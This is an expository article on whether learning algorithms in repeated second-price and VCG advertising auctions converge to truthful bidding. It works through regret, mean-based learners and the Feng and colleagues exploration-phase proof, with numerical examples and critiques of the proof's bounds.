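# Do Learning Bidders End Up Bidding Their True Values?

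## Truthful bidding and what it means to learn it

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey introduced the format in 1961, and it is often called a Vickrey auction. A bidder's true value is the most they would be willing to pay for the item. Bidding exactly that amount, which economists call truthful bidding, never does worse than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. This is not true of a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. There, a bidder has to guess the rivals' bids to know how far below their true value to bid.

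Even when a bid is provably best, a bidder learning by trial may not find it. Software does much of the bidding in online advertising. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) describes a typical arrangement in which an advertiser enters a few parameters on a website and an agent then bids for the advertiser in a long sequence of auctions. The agent usually runs a general-purpose learning algorithm, which shifts its bids toward whatever has worked well so far and need not contain any knowledge of auction theory. Theorems support both answers to whether such bidders end up bidding their true values, and interpreting them requires care about what counts as a learner and what "converges" means.

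### Why no bid beats the true value

In a second-price auction, suppose a bidder's true value is v, their bid is b and the highest rival bid is m. If b is above m, the bidder wins, pays m and earns v − m. If b is below m, the bidder loses and earns nothing. The seller breaks ties at random. The bidder's own bid determines only whether they win, and m determines the price. The bidder therefore wants to win whenever m is below v and lose whenever m is above v, and bidding v does this for every possible m. Brown University's lecture notes *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) illustrate this with a plot of payoff against bid, which is flat except for a single step at m.

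A bid b below the true value v gives the same result as a truthful bid unless m falls between the two. If m is lower than b, the bidder wins and pays m with either bid, and if m is higher than v, the bidder loses with either. In between, the truthful bid wins at a profit of v − m, while the low bid loses and earns zero. Similarly, a bid above v changes the result only when m falls between v and b. The high bid then wins, but the bidder pays more than the item is worth to them.

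That gives the fact on which nearly everything about learning in these auctions depends. A bid b below v loses something only when m lies between b and v, and a bid b above v loses something only when m lies between v and b. Here is a bidder with v = 0.5 who bids 0.3:

| Highest rival bid m | Payoff from bidding 0.5 | Payoff from bidding 0.3 | Cost of the low bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
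| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If m is also 0.3, the bidder wins the tie half the time, so the low bid earns 0.1 less on average than the truthful bid. If the same bidder bid 0.7 against a rival bid of 0.6, it would win the item at a loss of 0.1. Against every lower rival bid in the table, bidding 0.7 would earn the same as bidding truthfully.

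A bid is weakly dominant if it does at least as well as any other whatever the rivals do, and strictly better in some cases. That the dominance is only weak matters for a learner, because the loss from a false bid depends on what the rivals bid. If m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a bid of b earns (v − b)²/2 less per round on average than a truthful bid. For the bidder above, truthful bidding earns 0.125 a round. Bidding 0.3 loses 0.02 of that, or 16%, while bidding 0.45 loses 1%. If instead the only rival bids 0.1 in every round, every bid above 0.1 earns 0.4, and a thousand rounds of experience would give this bidder no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.9.

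### Stable outcomes other than the truthful one

A Nash equilibrium is a set of bids such that no bidder could gain by changing their own bid alone. Truthful bidding by everyone is one of many. Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2006) note in *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* that it is the only one in which nobody uses a weakly dominated bid.

Suppose the high bidder values the item at 1 and the runner-up values it at 0.5. If both bid truthfully, the high bidder wins and the seller gets 0.5. Now suppose the high bidder bids 0.8 and the runner-up bids 0.1. The high bidder wins, pays 0.1 and earns 0.9, and the only effect a different bid could have is losing the item. The runner-up earns nothing, but to win it would have to bid above 0.8 and pay 0.8 for an item it values at 0.5. Neither bidder can gain by changing its bid, and the seller gets 0.1 instead of 0.5.

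The seller can also do better than under truthful bidding. Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, point out that with these values any two bids between 0.5 and 1 are stable if the high-value bidder's is larger. Bids of 0.9 and 0.7 would bring in 0.7. If the runner-up bids 1.2 and the high-value bidder bids 0, the wrong person gets the item for free, and the high-value bidder cannot profitably outbid the runner-up. In each case, the untruthful bids persist because no rival bid falls between a bidder's bid and true value. The runner-up's bid of 0.1 would be a mistake against a rival bid of 0.3, but the high-value bidder never bids that.

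This persists even when each bidder's value varies and nobody knows the others' values. Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, worked out every equilibrium of the single-item auction with three or more bidders and private, independently drawn values, and Blume and colleagues extended the result to several identical units. Apart from truthful bidding, the typical equilibrium has a threshold, say 0.6. Bidders with values above it bid truthfully. Below it, one particular bidder always bids 0.6 and all the others bid zero. If the particular bidder has a value of 0.4, bidding 0.6 does no harm, because the bidder loses if anyone else bids more than 0.6 and otherwise wins and pays nothing. The others gain nothing by bidding below 0.6, since such a bid could never win. Whenever the others' values are all under the threshold, the seller gets zero.

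Blume and colleagues show that, with three or more bidders, any positive reserve price removes all of these equilibria and leaves only the one in which everyone whose value exceeds the reserve bids truthfully. The particular bidder now has to stay out when their value is below the reserve, since winning would mean paying at least that much. That gives the others some chance of winning with a modest bid, so they start to make modest bids. Their bids fill the range where no rival used to bid and overbidding was free, so a false bid there can now cost the bidder money. Blume and colleagues describe this process as a contagion.

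### Regret and the algorithms that keep it low

In the repeated version of the auction, the same bidders compete in every round for a new copy of the item. Kolumbus and Nisan assume fixed values, which stay the same in every round, while Feng and colleagues use redrawn values, where each bidder draws a new value every round.

The standard yardstick for a learner is regret: the total payoff of the best single bid in hindsight minus the payoff actually earned. Over T rounds,

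R(T) = max over b of Σ u_t(b) − Σ u_t(b_t),

where u_t(b) is what a bid of b would have earned in round t and b_t is the bid the learner made. In a second-price auction with fixed values this simplifies a good deal. The true value is weakly dominant, so no single bid can beat it in hindsight, and regret comes down to a sum over the costly rounds only, those in which m fell between the learner's bid and v. Suppose the bidder with v = 0.5 bids 0.3 four times, against rival bids of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The bidder earns 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7. Truthful bidding would have earned 0.8. The regret is 0.1, and all of it comes from the second round.

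When values are redrawn, a single bid is a poor benchmark because a sensible bidder bids more when the item is worth more. The benchmark is instead the best fixed rule that assigns a bid to each possible value, as in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023). Bidding your value is one such rule.

A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round, R(T)/T, goes to zero as T grows. This requirement is usually demanding because it must hold for every possible sequence of payoffs, including sequences an opponent designs to be difficult. Hartline's (2026) review, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that no algorithm without randomness can meet it, because an opponent who can predict the next action can make that action worthless. Follow the leader, the obvious method of always playing whatever has earned the most so far, fails in this way.

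Multiplicative weights is the best-known algorithm that succeeds. It plays each bid with probability proportional to the exponential of the learning rate times that bid's total past payoff:

p(b) = exp(η·U(b)) / Σ exp(η·U(b′)),

where U(b) is the total that b would have earned up to now, the sum runs over all available bids b′, and the learning rate η sets how strongly past payoffs move the bids. (Hartline writes the same rule with powers of 1 + ε in place of the exponential.) After the four rounds above, the bid of 0.5 has a total of 0.8 and the bid of 0.3 a total of 0.7. If these were the only two bids available, a learner with η = 1 would now choose the truthful one 52% of the time, and a learner with η = 10 would choose it 73% of the time. Only differences between totals matter. Two bids that have earned the same amount keep the same probability, however many rounds go by.

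Hartline bounds the average regret per round at 2h√(ln k / n) for a bidder with k possible bids, payoffs between 0 and h, and a learning rate tuned to a known number of rounds n. If the bidder's value is 1 and bids run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the bound is about 0.043 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.0043 after a million.

Braverman and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, introduced a second way of classifying learners. A mean-based learner rarely plays a bid whose total past payoff is clearly below another bid's. More precisely, whenever one bid's total trails another's by more than γT, the learner plays the trailing bid with probability at most γ, where γ is a small number that shrinks toward zero as the horizon T grows. With 10,000 rounds and γ = 0.01, any bid that is more than 100 behind gets at most a 1% chance. When values are redrawn, the learner keeps separate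 totals for each possible value. Feng and colleagues list multiplicative weights and several other common algorithms as mean-based, but Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, point out that multiplicative weights qualifies only if the learning rate is constant and the horizon is known in advance. The usual open-ended version, whose learning rate falls over time, is not mean-based.

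No-regret and mean-based algorithms overlap but are not the same. Durmann and Kleber (2026) explain in *Mean-based algorithms* that a no-regret guarantee describes how well an algorithm has done so far, while the mean-based property describes what it will do next. Follow the leader is mean-based because it never plays a trailing bid, but it is not no-regret, since Hartline gives a sequence of payoffs on which it earns nothing while either fixed action earns about half the maximum.

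Learning also depends on what the bidder observes. With full feedback, it finds out after each round what every bid would have earned. With bandit feedback (named after slot machines), it finds out only the payoff of the bid it made. In a second-price auction, bandit feedback makes overbidding easier to detect than underbidding. An overbidder who wins at a price above its true value sees a negative payoff, but an underbidder who loses sees a payoff of zero whether or not a higher bid would have been profitable. For example, a bid of 0.3 earns zero against a rival bid of 0.4, where a bid of 0.5 would have made a profit, and also against a rival bid of 0.9, where no bid would have made a profit.

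Learners deal with bandit feedback by experimenting. Hartline's version of EXP3, which adapts multiplicative weights to this setting, picks a bid at random some small fraction of the time and scales up the payoffs it observes. If it plays a bid one time in ten and earns 0.1 from it, it credits that bid with 1.0, which makes the totals correct on average. Learning is slower than with full feedback. For the bidder with 101 possible bids, the best guarantee that Hartline reports for EXP3 allows an average regret of about 0.57 per round after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.043 with full feedback. Durmann and Kleber prove a related limit, that under bandit feedback a mean-based learner's γ cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far.

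### Three meanings of "converges"

Researchers use "converge" for results of quite different strength. The weakest sense concerns averages over time. Kolumbus and Nisan say the dynamics converge if the shares of rounds in which each combination of bids has occurred settle near some fixed distribution. A bidder who always alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 converges in this sense, to a distribution with half its weight on each, without ever bidding the average of 0.5. That may be enough for a seller who cares about average revenue.

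Last-iterate convergence is the stronger claim that the bids played in late rounds settle down. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that when two no-regret learners play a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies always approach an equilibrium, but the strategies they actually play may cycle or behave chaotically. They also warn about guarantees that cover only the final round, T. In these games, a learner could satisfy such a guarantee by running any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and then playing the average of its past strategies, even if its play had cycled until then. A useful guarantee therefore has to hold at every late round.

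Learners randomize, so an unlucky start can send a run off course, and most theorems hold only with high probability, meaning in at least a stated share of runs. This condition can be added to either of the other two senses. Feng and colleagues prove that in any given late round each bidder bids truthfully with at least a stated probability. Kolumbus and Nisan's definition applies the condition to long-run averages. A positive result for any given late round is strong. Averages are enough for a negative result, because a bidder who keeps making a fixed share of false bids in the long run cannot be settling on the truthful one.

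### Why low regret does not pick out the truthful outcome

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of bids from which no bidder gains by committing in advance to one fixed bid. If a mediator drew a pair of bids from the distribution and told each bidder their own, each would do at least as well by following the mediator as by always making the same bid. Hartline sets out a standard theorem that a sequence of play leaves no bidder with regret if and only if the joint distribution of bids over that sequence is a coarse correlated equilibrium. So when every bidder is a no-regret learner, this distribution approaches the set of such equilibria.

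That set is large and contains every Nash equilibrium, including the one with bids of 0.8 and 0.1, as well as every mixture of its members. For example, bidders with values of 1 and 0.5 who play (0.8, 0.1) in half the rounds and (0.6, 0.4) in the other half are in a coarse correlated equilibrium with an average price of 0.25. Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that the concept is too wide to predict revenue, and they recall a simple construction that lets no-regret learners reach any coarse correlated equilibrium. Each learner follows a fixed schedule of bids that reproduces the equilibrium for as long as the other does the same, and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the other ever departs from the schedule. Both learners satisfy the no-regret guarantee.

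This is because regret in a second-price auction builds up only in rounds where m falls between the bid and the true value. The learner's average regret can therefore go to zero if its bids approach v or if the rival bids stop falling in that gap. At 0.8 and 0.1, neither bidder has any regret in any round. Blume and colleagues similarly observe that in every equilibrium of the auction with redrawn values, the bidders would not want to change their bids even after seeing everyone's values.

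Outside auctions, the no-regret guarantee permits even stranger behavior. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that in some games no-regret algorithms can converge quickly to a coarse correlated equilibrium even though every player, in every round, uses a strategy that some alternative beats no matter what the others do. Nisan and Zerah prove that two no-regret sellers in a standard pricing game can hold their prices arbitrarily far above the competitive level. Both results rely on algorithms chosen or built to produce these outcomes. When Nisan and Zerah ran multiplicative weights in the pricing game, prices went to the competitive level.

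Their explanation is that ordinary learners are also "domination-avoiding", meaning they almost never play an action that some alternative has strictly beaten in nearly every round so far. All mean-based learners have this property, and together such learners drop every action that can be eliminated as strictly dominated. This helps little in a second-price auction, because false bids are only weakly dominated. A bid of 0.3 ties with the truthful 0.5 in every round where m falls outside the gap between them, and a tie does not count as being beaten. If a rival bid 0.4 in a fifth of the rounds and 0.1 in the rest, the truthful bid would strictly beat 0.3 in only that fifth, far too few rounds for the definition to rule out 0.3.

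The mean-based property becomes relevant at that point because it depends on totals. In the same example, the bid of 0.3 falls behind by 0.1 every fifth round, or 0.02 per round on average. This shortfall grows linearly with the number of rounds, so it eventually exceeds the threshold γT, and the learner then almost stops using that bid. But if the rival stops bidding 0.4 early on, the shortfall stops growing while the threshold continues to grow, and a learner can keep bidding 0.3 indefinitely and still be mean-based.

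## Proof that learners bid truthfully when values are redrawn

If rivals bid truthfully and draw new values every round, their bids reach every level again and again, so the shortfall of any false bid against truthful bidding keeps growing. Feng and colleagues use this observation to prove that mean-based bidders in a repeated second-price auction bid truthfully with high probability in any given late round, as long as all of them start with a long stretch of random bidding.

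The mean-based property alone would not give this result. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, prove that when every player in a finite game is a mean-based learner, play settles with probability one on actions that survive the repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. In the pricing games they study, only a few prices at or near the competitive level survive. In a second-price auction every bid survives, because false bids are only weakly dominated. Feng and colleagues therefore needed further assumptions, under which every false bid does steadily worse than truthful bidding.

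### The assumptions and the guarantee

In each round, n bidders compete for one item. Values and bids lie on a grid of H evenly spaced levels, 1/H, 2/H, ..., 1. Each bidder draws a new value every round from its own distribution, independently of earlier rounds, and nobody needs to know the distributions.

The theorem also requires each level on the grid to have probability at least τ of being the highest rival value. With two bidders and ten equally likely values, τ is 0.1. With three bidders, it falls to 0.01, because the highest rival value is 0.1, the lowest level, only when both rivals draw it.

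Each bidder uses a mean-based algorithm and keeps separate totals for each possible value. Feng and colleagues let the rate γ vary with time so that the result covers every later round and does not depend on a fixed horizon. The threshold γT becomes γ_t·t in round t, which keeps rising even though γ_t falls to zero.

The total for a bid at a given value counts what that bid would have earned at that value in every past round, including rounds in which the bidder had a different value. A bidder who sees the highest rival bid can calculate this total. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* shows that a simpler method, running a separate copy of the algorithm for each value, is also mean-based. With ten equally likely values, each copy learns from only about a tenth of the rounds.

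Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, distinguish two versions of multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time. The version that multiplies the total past payoff by the current rate is mean-based. The version that multiplies each payoff by the rate in effect when that payoff arrived is not, because it gives early rounds more weight than late ones.

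The last assumption is an exploration phase. For the first T₀ rounds, every bidder ignores its value and picks a bid uniformly at random from the grid. Suppose that T₀ is large enough for exp(−τ²T₀/(32n²H²)) to be at most 1/2, and that γ_t is at most τ/(8nH) from round T₀ on. Then in any later round t, whatever a bidder's value, Feng and colleagues' theorem puts the probability that it bids truthfully at no less than

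1 − Hγ_t − 4·exp(−τ²T₀/(32n²H²)).

The term Hγ_t accounts for the false bids that a learner still plays occasionally when its learning has gone well, and it shrinks to zero. The last term accounts for cases where the learning has gone wrong. It depends on the length of the exploration phase and does not shrink as the auctions continue.

### Building a lead during exploration

For a given value, the proof tracks the truthful bid's lead over a false bid, which is the truthful bid's total payoff minus the false bid's. This lead never shrinks, because the truthful bid does at least as well as any other in every round. The proof has to show that the lead grows fast enough.

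Let b be a false bid for a bidder with value v. During exploration, all the rivals bid exactly b with probability 1/H^(n−1). Feng and colleagues take τ to be no larger than this, without loss of generality, because a smaller τ also satisfies the assumption. Suppose the rivals all bid b. If b is above v, the false bid ties, wins with probability 1/n, and pays at least 1/H more than the item is worth to the bidder, while the truthful bid would have lost and paid nothing. If b is below v, the truthful bid wins at a profit of at least 1/H, while the false bid ties and loses with probability at least 1/n. In either case the truthful bid's lead grows by at least 1/H with probability at least τ/n, so it grows by at least τ/(nH) per round on average.

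For two bidders with ten equally likely values, that floor is 0.005 per round, and some false bids cost exactly that much. Bidding 0.4 with a value of 0.5 changes the result only when the rival bids exactly 0.4. The truthful bid then earns 0.1, and the low bid earns it half the time. The low bid therefore costs an average of 0.05 in one round out of ten, or 0.005 per round. Bids farther from the true value cost more, so a bid of 0.3 costs 0.02 per round.

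The example also shows why the seller must break ties at random. If the bidder won every tie, a bid of 0.4 would do as well as 0.5 against every rival bid on the grid, so the bidder could not learn from experience to prefer one over the other.

Rounds in the exploration phase are independent, so a standard Chernoff bound limits how likely the truthful bid's total lead over a given false bid is to fall far below its expected value. After T₀ rounds, that lead is at least τT₀/(2nH), half the guaranteed minimum of its expected value, except with probability at most exp(−τ²T₀/(2n²H²)).

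### Keeping the lead after exploration

When exploration ends, the learners start responding to their totals, so their bids depend on the whole history. Feng and colleagues handle this with a good event, which holds at time T if the truthful bid leads every false bid by at least τT/(4nH), for every bidder and every value. With high probability, exploration produces twice that lead.

Since γ_t is at most τ/(8nH), the mean-based threshold at T₀ is at most τT₀/(8nH), which is half the gap between truthful and false bids that the good event requires. Every false bid therefore trails the truthful bid by more than the threshold, so each learner plays it with probability at most γ_t. In the first round after exploration, the bidders switch from bidding randomly to bidding truthfully almost always.

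This makes the good event self-sustaining. If every rival bids truthfully, the highest rival bid equals the highest rival value, which equals any given level b with probability at least τ, so the argument about ties from exploration still applies. The probability that some rival bids untruthfully is at most (n−1)Hγ_t, and the upper bound on γ_t keeps this small enough that the lead grows by at least τ/(2nH) per round on average. This holds whatever happened in earlier rounds, because the new values do not depend on the past.

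The lead grows on average but can stall for a while, and the proof has to allow for this. Feng and colleagues divide the time after T₀ into blocks. Each block lasts until the rising threshold γ_t·t reaches the lead that the good event guaranteed at the start of the block, so every learner must bid almost truthfully throughout the block even if the lead does not grow. The threshold starts each block at no more than half the guaranteed lead, and γ_t never rises, so the elapsed time at least doubles by the end of the block.

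Within a block, each round's bids depend on earlier ones, so the Chernoff bound no longer applies. Azuma's inequality gives a similar bound for dependent rounds, as long as the expected gain in each round, given everything that happened before, is at least some fixed amount. If that amount is τ/(2nH), the lead grows by at least Lτ/(4nH) over a block of length L, except with probability at most exp(−Lτ²/(32n²H²)). Added to the lead at the start of the block, this growth is just enough to make the good event hold again at the end.

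The blocks also keep the sum of the failure probabilities finite, whereas a fixed chance of failure in every round would make it grow without limit. Let q = exp(−τ²T₀/(32n²H²)). The exploration phase and the first block each contribute at most q to the sum, the second block at most q², the third at most q⁴, and so on. When q is at most 1/2, the sum is at most 4q, which is the last term in the theorem.

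### How much exploration the bound requires

For two bidders, ten levels and τ = 0.1, the exponent τ²T₀/(32n²H²) is T₀ divided by 1.28 million. Reducing 4q to 1% therefore takes T₀ = 1.28 million × ln 400, or about 7.7 million rounds. By then the truthful bid's average lead is at least 38,000, while the good event requires a lead of about 9,600 and the threshold is at most about 4,800. The theorem then guarantees truthful bidding with probability at least 98.4% in the first round after exploration, and this bound rises toward 99% as γ_t falls.

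With q = 0.0025, the series for the remaining risk adds up to about 0.5%, and the blocks after the first contribute less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Each further tenfold cut in the failure bound requires only another 2.9 million rounds of exploration.

The requirement grows quickly with the number of bidders and levels. When all values are equally likely, τ is 1/H^(n−1), and T₀ is proportional to n²H^(2n). The last column covers all bidders, values and false bids at once, as the next subsection explains.

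| Bidders | Levels | τ | Ceiling on γ_t | T₀ for a 1% bound | T₀ covering all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.000625 | 7.7 million | 14.3 million |
| 3 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00004 | 1.7 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.000006 | 77 billion | 203 billion |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.00000025 | 48 trillion | 97 trillion |

At ten auctions a second, 7.7 million rounds take about nine days, and 1.7 billion take more than five years. That many rounds is sufficient, but learning could be much faster. Feng and colleagues report that their simulated bidders converge much sooner than the theory predicts. The bound is also large because it allows time for bidders to correct the mistakes that matter least, which take the longest to notice. With five bidders, someone with a value of 0.2 who bids 0.1 is worse off only when all four rivals bid 0.1, which happens once in 10,000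 rounds. The mistake lowers the bidder's average payoff by 0.000008 per round. A bidder with a value of 0.9 who bids 0.8 gets a worse result in about 17% of rounds and will find out far sooner.

The ceiling on γ_t can require a longer exploration phase than the failure bound does. Durmann and Kleber prove that a version of multiplicative weights with full feedback is mean-based with γ_t = ln(√t + 5)/√t. At 7.7 million rounds, this γ_t is about 0.0029, more than four times the ceiling of 0.000625. It does not fall to the ceiling until about round 240 million, so the proof requires an exploration phase of about that length for this algorithm. The failure bound is negligible by then.

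Under bandit feedback, the rate that Durmann and Kleber prove for their version of EXP3 would reach the ceiling only after about 2.6 × 10²⁰ rounds. That number probably reflects how hard such rates are to prove more than how slowly the algorithm learns. Their lower bound does not rule out rates as small as 1/(2√(t+2)), which would reach the ceiling after about 640,000 rounds.

Follow the leader with full feedback easily meets this condition because its rate is zero from the start. The theorem therefore covers it, even though it is not a no-regret algorithm. Feng and colleagues describe their bidders as no-regret learners, but the proof uses only the mean-based property.

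### Does the stated probability cover everything at once?

The good event has to hold for every bidder, value and false bid simultaneously. A bidder's lead grows after exploration because its rivals bid truthfully, and they do so only if each of them has a large enough lead at whatever value it draws. The Chernoff and Azuma steps in Feng and colleagues' proof each bound the chance of failure for a single bidder, value and false bid. As written, the proof then uses that bound for the whole good event, which understates the chance that the event fails.

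A union bound repairs it. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. There are nH(H−1) combinations of bidder, value and false bid, or 180 in the two-bidder example. Multiplying the failure probability of every block by this number gives a corrected last term of

4nH(H−1)·exp(−τ²T₀/(32n²H²)).

The rest of the argument is unchanged, so the conclusion still holds with a longer exploration phase. T₀ depends on the number of combinations only through its logarithm, so the required exploration less than doubles, from 7.7 million rounds to 14.3 million.

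A sharper form of Azuma's inequality cuts the corrected requirement from 14.3 million rounds to about 3.6 million. It applies because the lead never shrinks and grows by at most 1 in any round, and it replaces the 32 in the exponent with 8.

The guarantee also covers one bidder in one round. All the bidders share the same good event, so the chance that everyone bids truthfully in a given round is at least 1 − nHγ_t minus the same failure term. In the example, immediately after exploration, the allowance for occasional false bids is 0.6% for one bidder and 1.25% for all of them.

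The theorem does not establish the much stronger claim that learners bid truthfully in every later round. Even when the good event holds forever, a learner may play false bids with probability up to Hγ_t in round t. If γ_t falls like 1/√t, the share of false bids goes to zero, but these bounds add up to infinity, so the number of false bids may grow without limit. Durmann and Kleber show that under bandit feedback with an unknown horizon, the rates γ_t always sum to infinity.

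### What the theorem leaves open

For any fixed T₀, the guaranteed probability stays below 1 however long the auctions continue. With 14.3 million rounds of exploration, for example, it approaches 99% as ordinary bidding continues. Only a longer exploration phase can raise that limit.

The theorem also does not describe play when the good event fails. The lead may only have grown more slowly than the proof requires, and the bidders could still become truthful. But worse outcomes are possible in principle. Feng and colleagues point out that even with redrawn values, there is an equilibrium in which one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0. The lowest bid on their grid is 1/H, and the equilibrium also holds with that bid in place of 0. Neither bidder loses anything by continuing, so no lead grows. The proof's only bound on how often learners end up in such a state is the overall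 failure probability.

The exploration phase is also a strong assumption about behavior. All the bidders must explore during the same rounds, since the argument depends on rivals bidding at random, and the theorem does not cover a bidder who joins later. Exploring is also expensive. With two bidders and ten equally likely values, a bidder earns an average of 0.0825 per round when both bid at random and 0.165 when both bid truthfully, so each would give up half its profit for 7.7 million rounds. The seller's average revenue is the same in both cases, because the lower of two random bids has the same average as the lower of two random values.

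As a result, the theorem also hardly deals with bidders adapting to one another. Feng and colleagues describe the difficult part as the interim period, when everyone is partly exploring and partly exploiting, but their exploration phase removes most of it. The learners gather all the evidence they need against random opponents and then become nearly truthful together. The proof does not apply to learners who respond to their totals from the first round, who could influence what their rivals learn before anyone has much evidence.

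### Several advertising positions

A web page often has room for more than one ad, and Feng and colleagues extend the theorem to that case. There are k positions and more than k bidders. The bidder with the j-th highest bid gets position j, which has a multiplier p_j representing how many clicks it attracts. A position's value to a bidder is its multiplier times the bidder's value per click.

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves pricing, each bidder pays for the harm its presence does to the others. Nath, in *Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, writes the payment as the total value the others would get without the bidder minus the total they get with the bidder present. Suppose two positions have multipliers 1 and 0.5, and three advertisers bid 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Without the top bidder, the others would get 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. With the top bidder, they get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the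 top bidder pays the difference, 0.4. The second bidder displaces only the third and pays 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

If the bids in descending order are b₁, b₂ and so on, the bidder in position i pays the sum of (p_j − p_{j+1})·b_{j+1} over positions j from i to k, with p_{k+1} = 0. The appendix of Feng and colleagues' paper has b_j in place of b_{j+1}. Under that formula, the winner of a single position would pay its own bid, as in a first-price auction, so b_j appears to be an indexing error. The result needs the standard payment, which uses b_{j+1}.

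A platform can charge these prices without knowing in advance how many clicks each position will get. *Online Ad Auctions* describes how to do this for the top advertiser. The platform charges the second-highest bid for each click on the top position and refunds the difference between successive bids for each click on a lower one. In the example, the advertiser pays 0.6 per click on the first position and gets back 0.4 per click on the second. At the stated click rates, the net payment is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, as before.

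Varian and Harris note in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in this auction. One way to see this is to treat each position as an upgrade on the one below. The top bidder in the example buys half a click at 0.2 per click by moving from no position to the second, and another half a click at 0.6 per click by moving from second to first. Each upgrade is a small second-price auction with its own price, set by a rival. A false bid lowers the bidder's payoff whenever one of the k highest rival bids falls between it and the true value.

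The proof therefore carries over with few changes. The assumption about τ now concerns the k-th highest rival value, because that is the bid a bidder must beat to get any position. The smallest possible loss from a false bid drops from 1/H to ρ/H, where ρ is the smallest gap between the multipliers of neighboring positions, counting the gap between the last position and nothing. The guarantee becomes

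1 − Hγ_t − 4·exp(−τ²ρ²T₀/(32n²H²)),

and the ceiling on γ_t becomes τρ/(8nH). With three bidders, ten equally likely values and multipliers of 1 and 0.5, τ is 0.01 and ρ is 0.5. The required exploration is four times that for a single position, about 6.9 billion rounds before any correction for the number of combinations.

This increase seems to come from the method of proof, not the auction. The proof counts only rounds in which all the rivals bid exactly b, which gives the truthful bid a lead of at least 0.00017 per round in this example. But with two positions and three bidders, each rival's bid sets the price of an upgrade. Against random rivals, bidding one level too high or too low loses 0.005 per round on average, 30 times as much. With one position and the same three bidders, the smallest loss from a mistake is only about 0.0007 per round. By this measure, adding a second position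 makes truthful bidding easier to learn.

### Which assumption does which work

Later papers disagree about why the theorem holds. Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the result to the long exploration phase, because they find that learners without one do not reach truthful bidding when values are fixed. Deng and colleagues likewise say that the argument relies on bidders learning the truthful equilibrium while they explore. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, instead credit the redrawn values, which keep changing the competition each bidder faces. They argue that whether bidders become truthful depends mainly on whether the ranking of the bidders stays stable over time.

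The proof needs both. Exploration creates the lead, and redrawn values make it grow as fast as the threshold.

Redrawing values every round is not enough on its own to make learners bid truthfully. Suppose two bidders draw new values every round from the ten-level grid, and both use follow the leader with full feedback and no exploration phase. One breaks ties toward the highest bid and the other toward the lowest. All totals are zero at the start, so they open with bids of 1 and 0.1. Against a bid of 0.1, bidding 1 earns as much as any other bid at every value. Against a bid of 1, no bid earns more than zero. Both bidders therefore repeat their opening bids forever. Although they are mean-based and their values change every round, the seller gets 0.1 per round, while truthful bidding would bring in 0.385 on average. Algorithms that start by randomizing, such as multiplicative weights, are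 less likely to get stuck, but the theorem does not cover them without the exploration phase.

The assumption about τ ensures that rivals' values fall everywhere they are needed to distinguish the truthful bid from other bids. Suppose a bidder with a value of 0.7 faces a truthful rival whose value is always either 0.2 or 0.9. Any bid from 0.3 to 0.8 wins when the rival's value is 0.2 and loses when it is 0.9. After exploration, the truthful bid therefore gains no further lead over the other bids in that range, even though the rival draws a new value every round. If the bidder settles on 0.3, the seller loses revenue, because the rival pays 0.3 instead of 0.7 whenever its value is 0.9.

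The mean-based property rules out learners that ignore the evidence from exploration. Two no-regret learners could explore for T₀ rounds and then follow a prearranged schedule in which one always bids 1 and the other always bids 0.1, as in the construction that Kolumbus and Nisan recall. Their average regret would still go to zero, since the exploration phase has a fixed length and the schedule adds no regret for either learner. A mean-based learner could not do this, because when exploration ends, the false bids trail the truthful bid by more than the threshold.

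With fixed values, the truthful bid still gains a lead in total payoff during exploration, but nothing makes that lead grow afterward. Suppose the high bidder's value is 1, the runner-up's is 0.5, and both bid truthfully once exploration ends. Every bid above 0.5 then earns the high bidder the same amount, and every bid below 1 earns the runner-up nothing. After 7.7 million rounds of exploration, the high bidder's truthful bid leads a bid of 0.9 by about 38,000, and the lead stays there. A mean-based learner can keep using a bid often unless that bid trails another by more than a threshold, which grows over time. With Durmann and Kleber's rate for multiplicative weights, the threshold passes 38,000 at about round 21 million. From then on, the high bidder could bid 0.9 as often as 1 and still be mean-based.

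## Bidders with fixed values who never learn to bid truthfully

Aggarwal and colleagues study fixed values because an advertiser may value a click at the same amount for a whole day or week, while auctions for such clicks take place many times a second. When values stay fixed, the truthful bid's advantage over other bids can stop growing early, and a standard learning algorithm then leaves the runner-up bidding below its true value forever. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for two bidders who use multiplicative weights.

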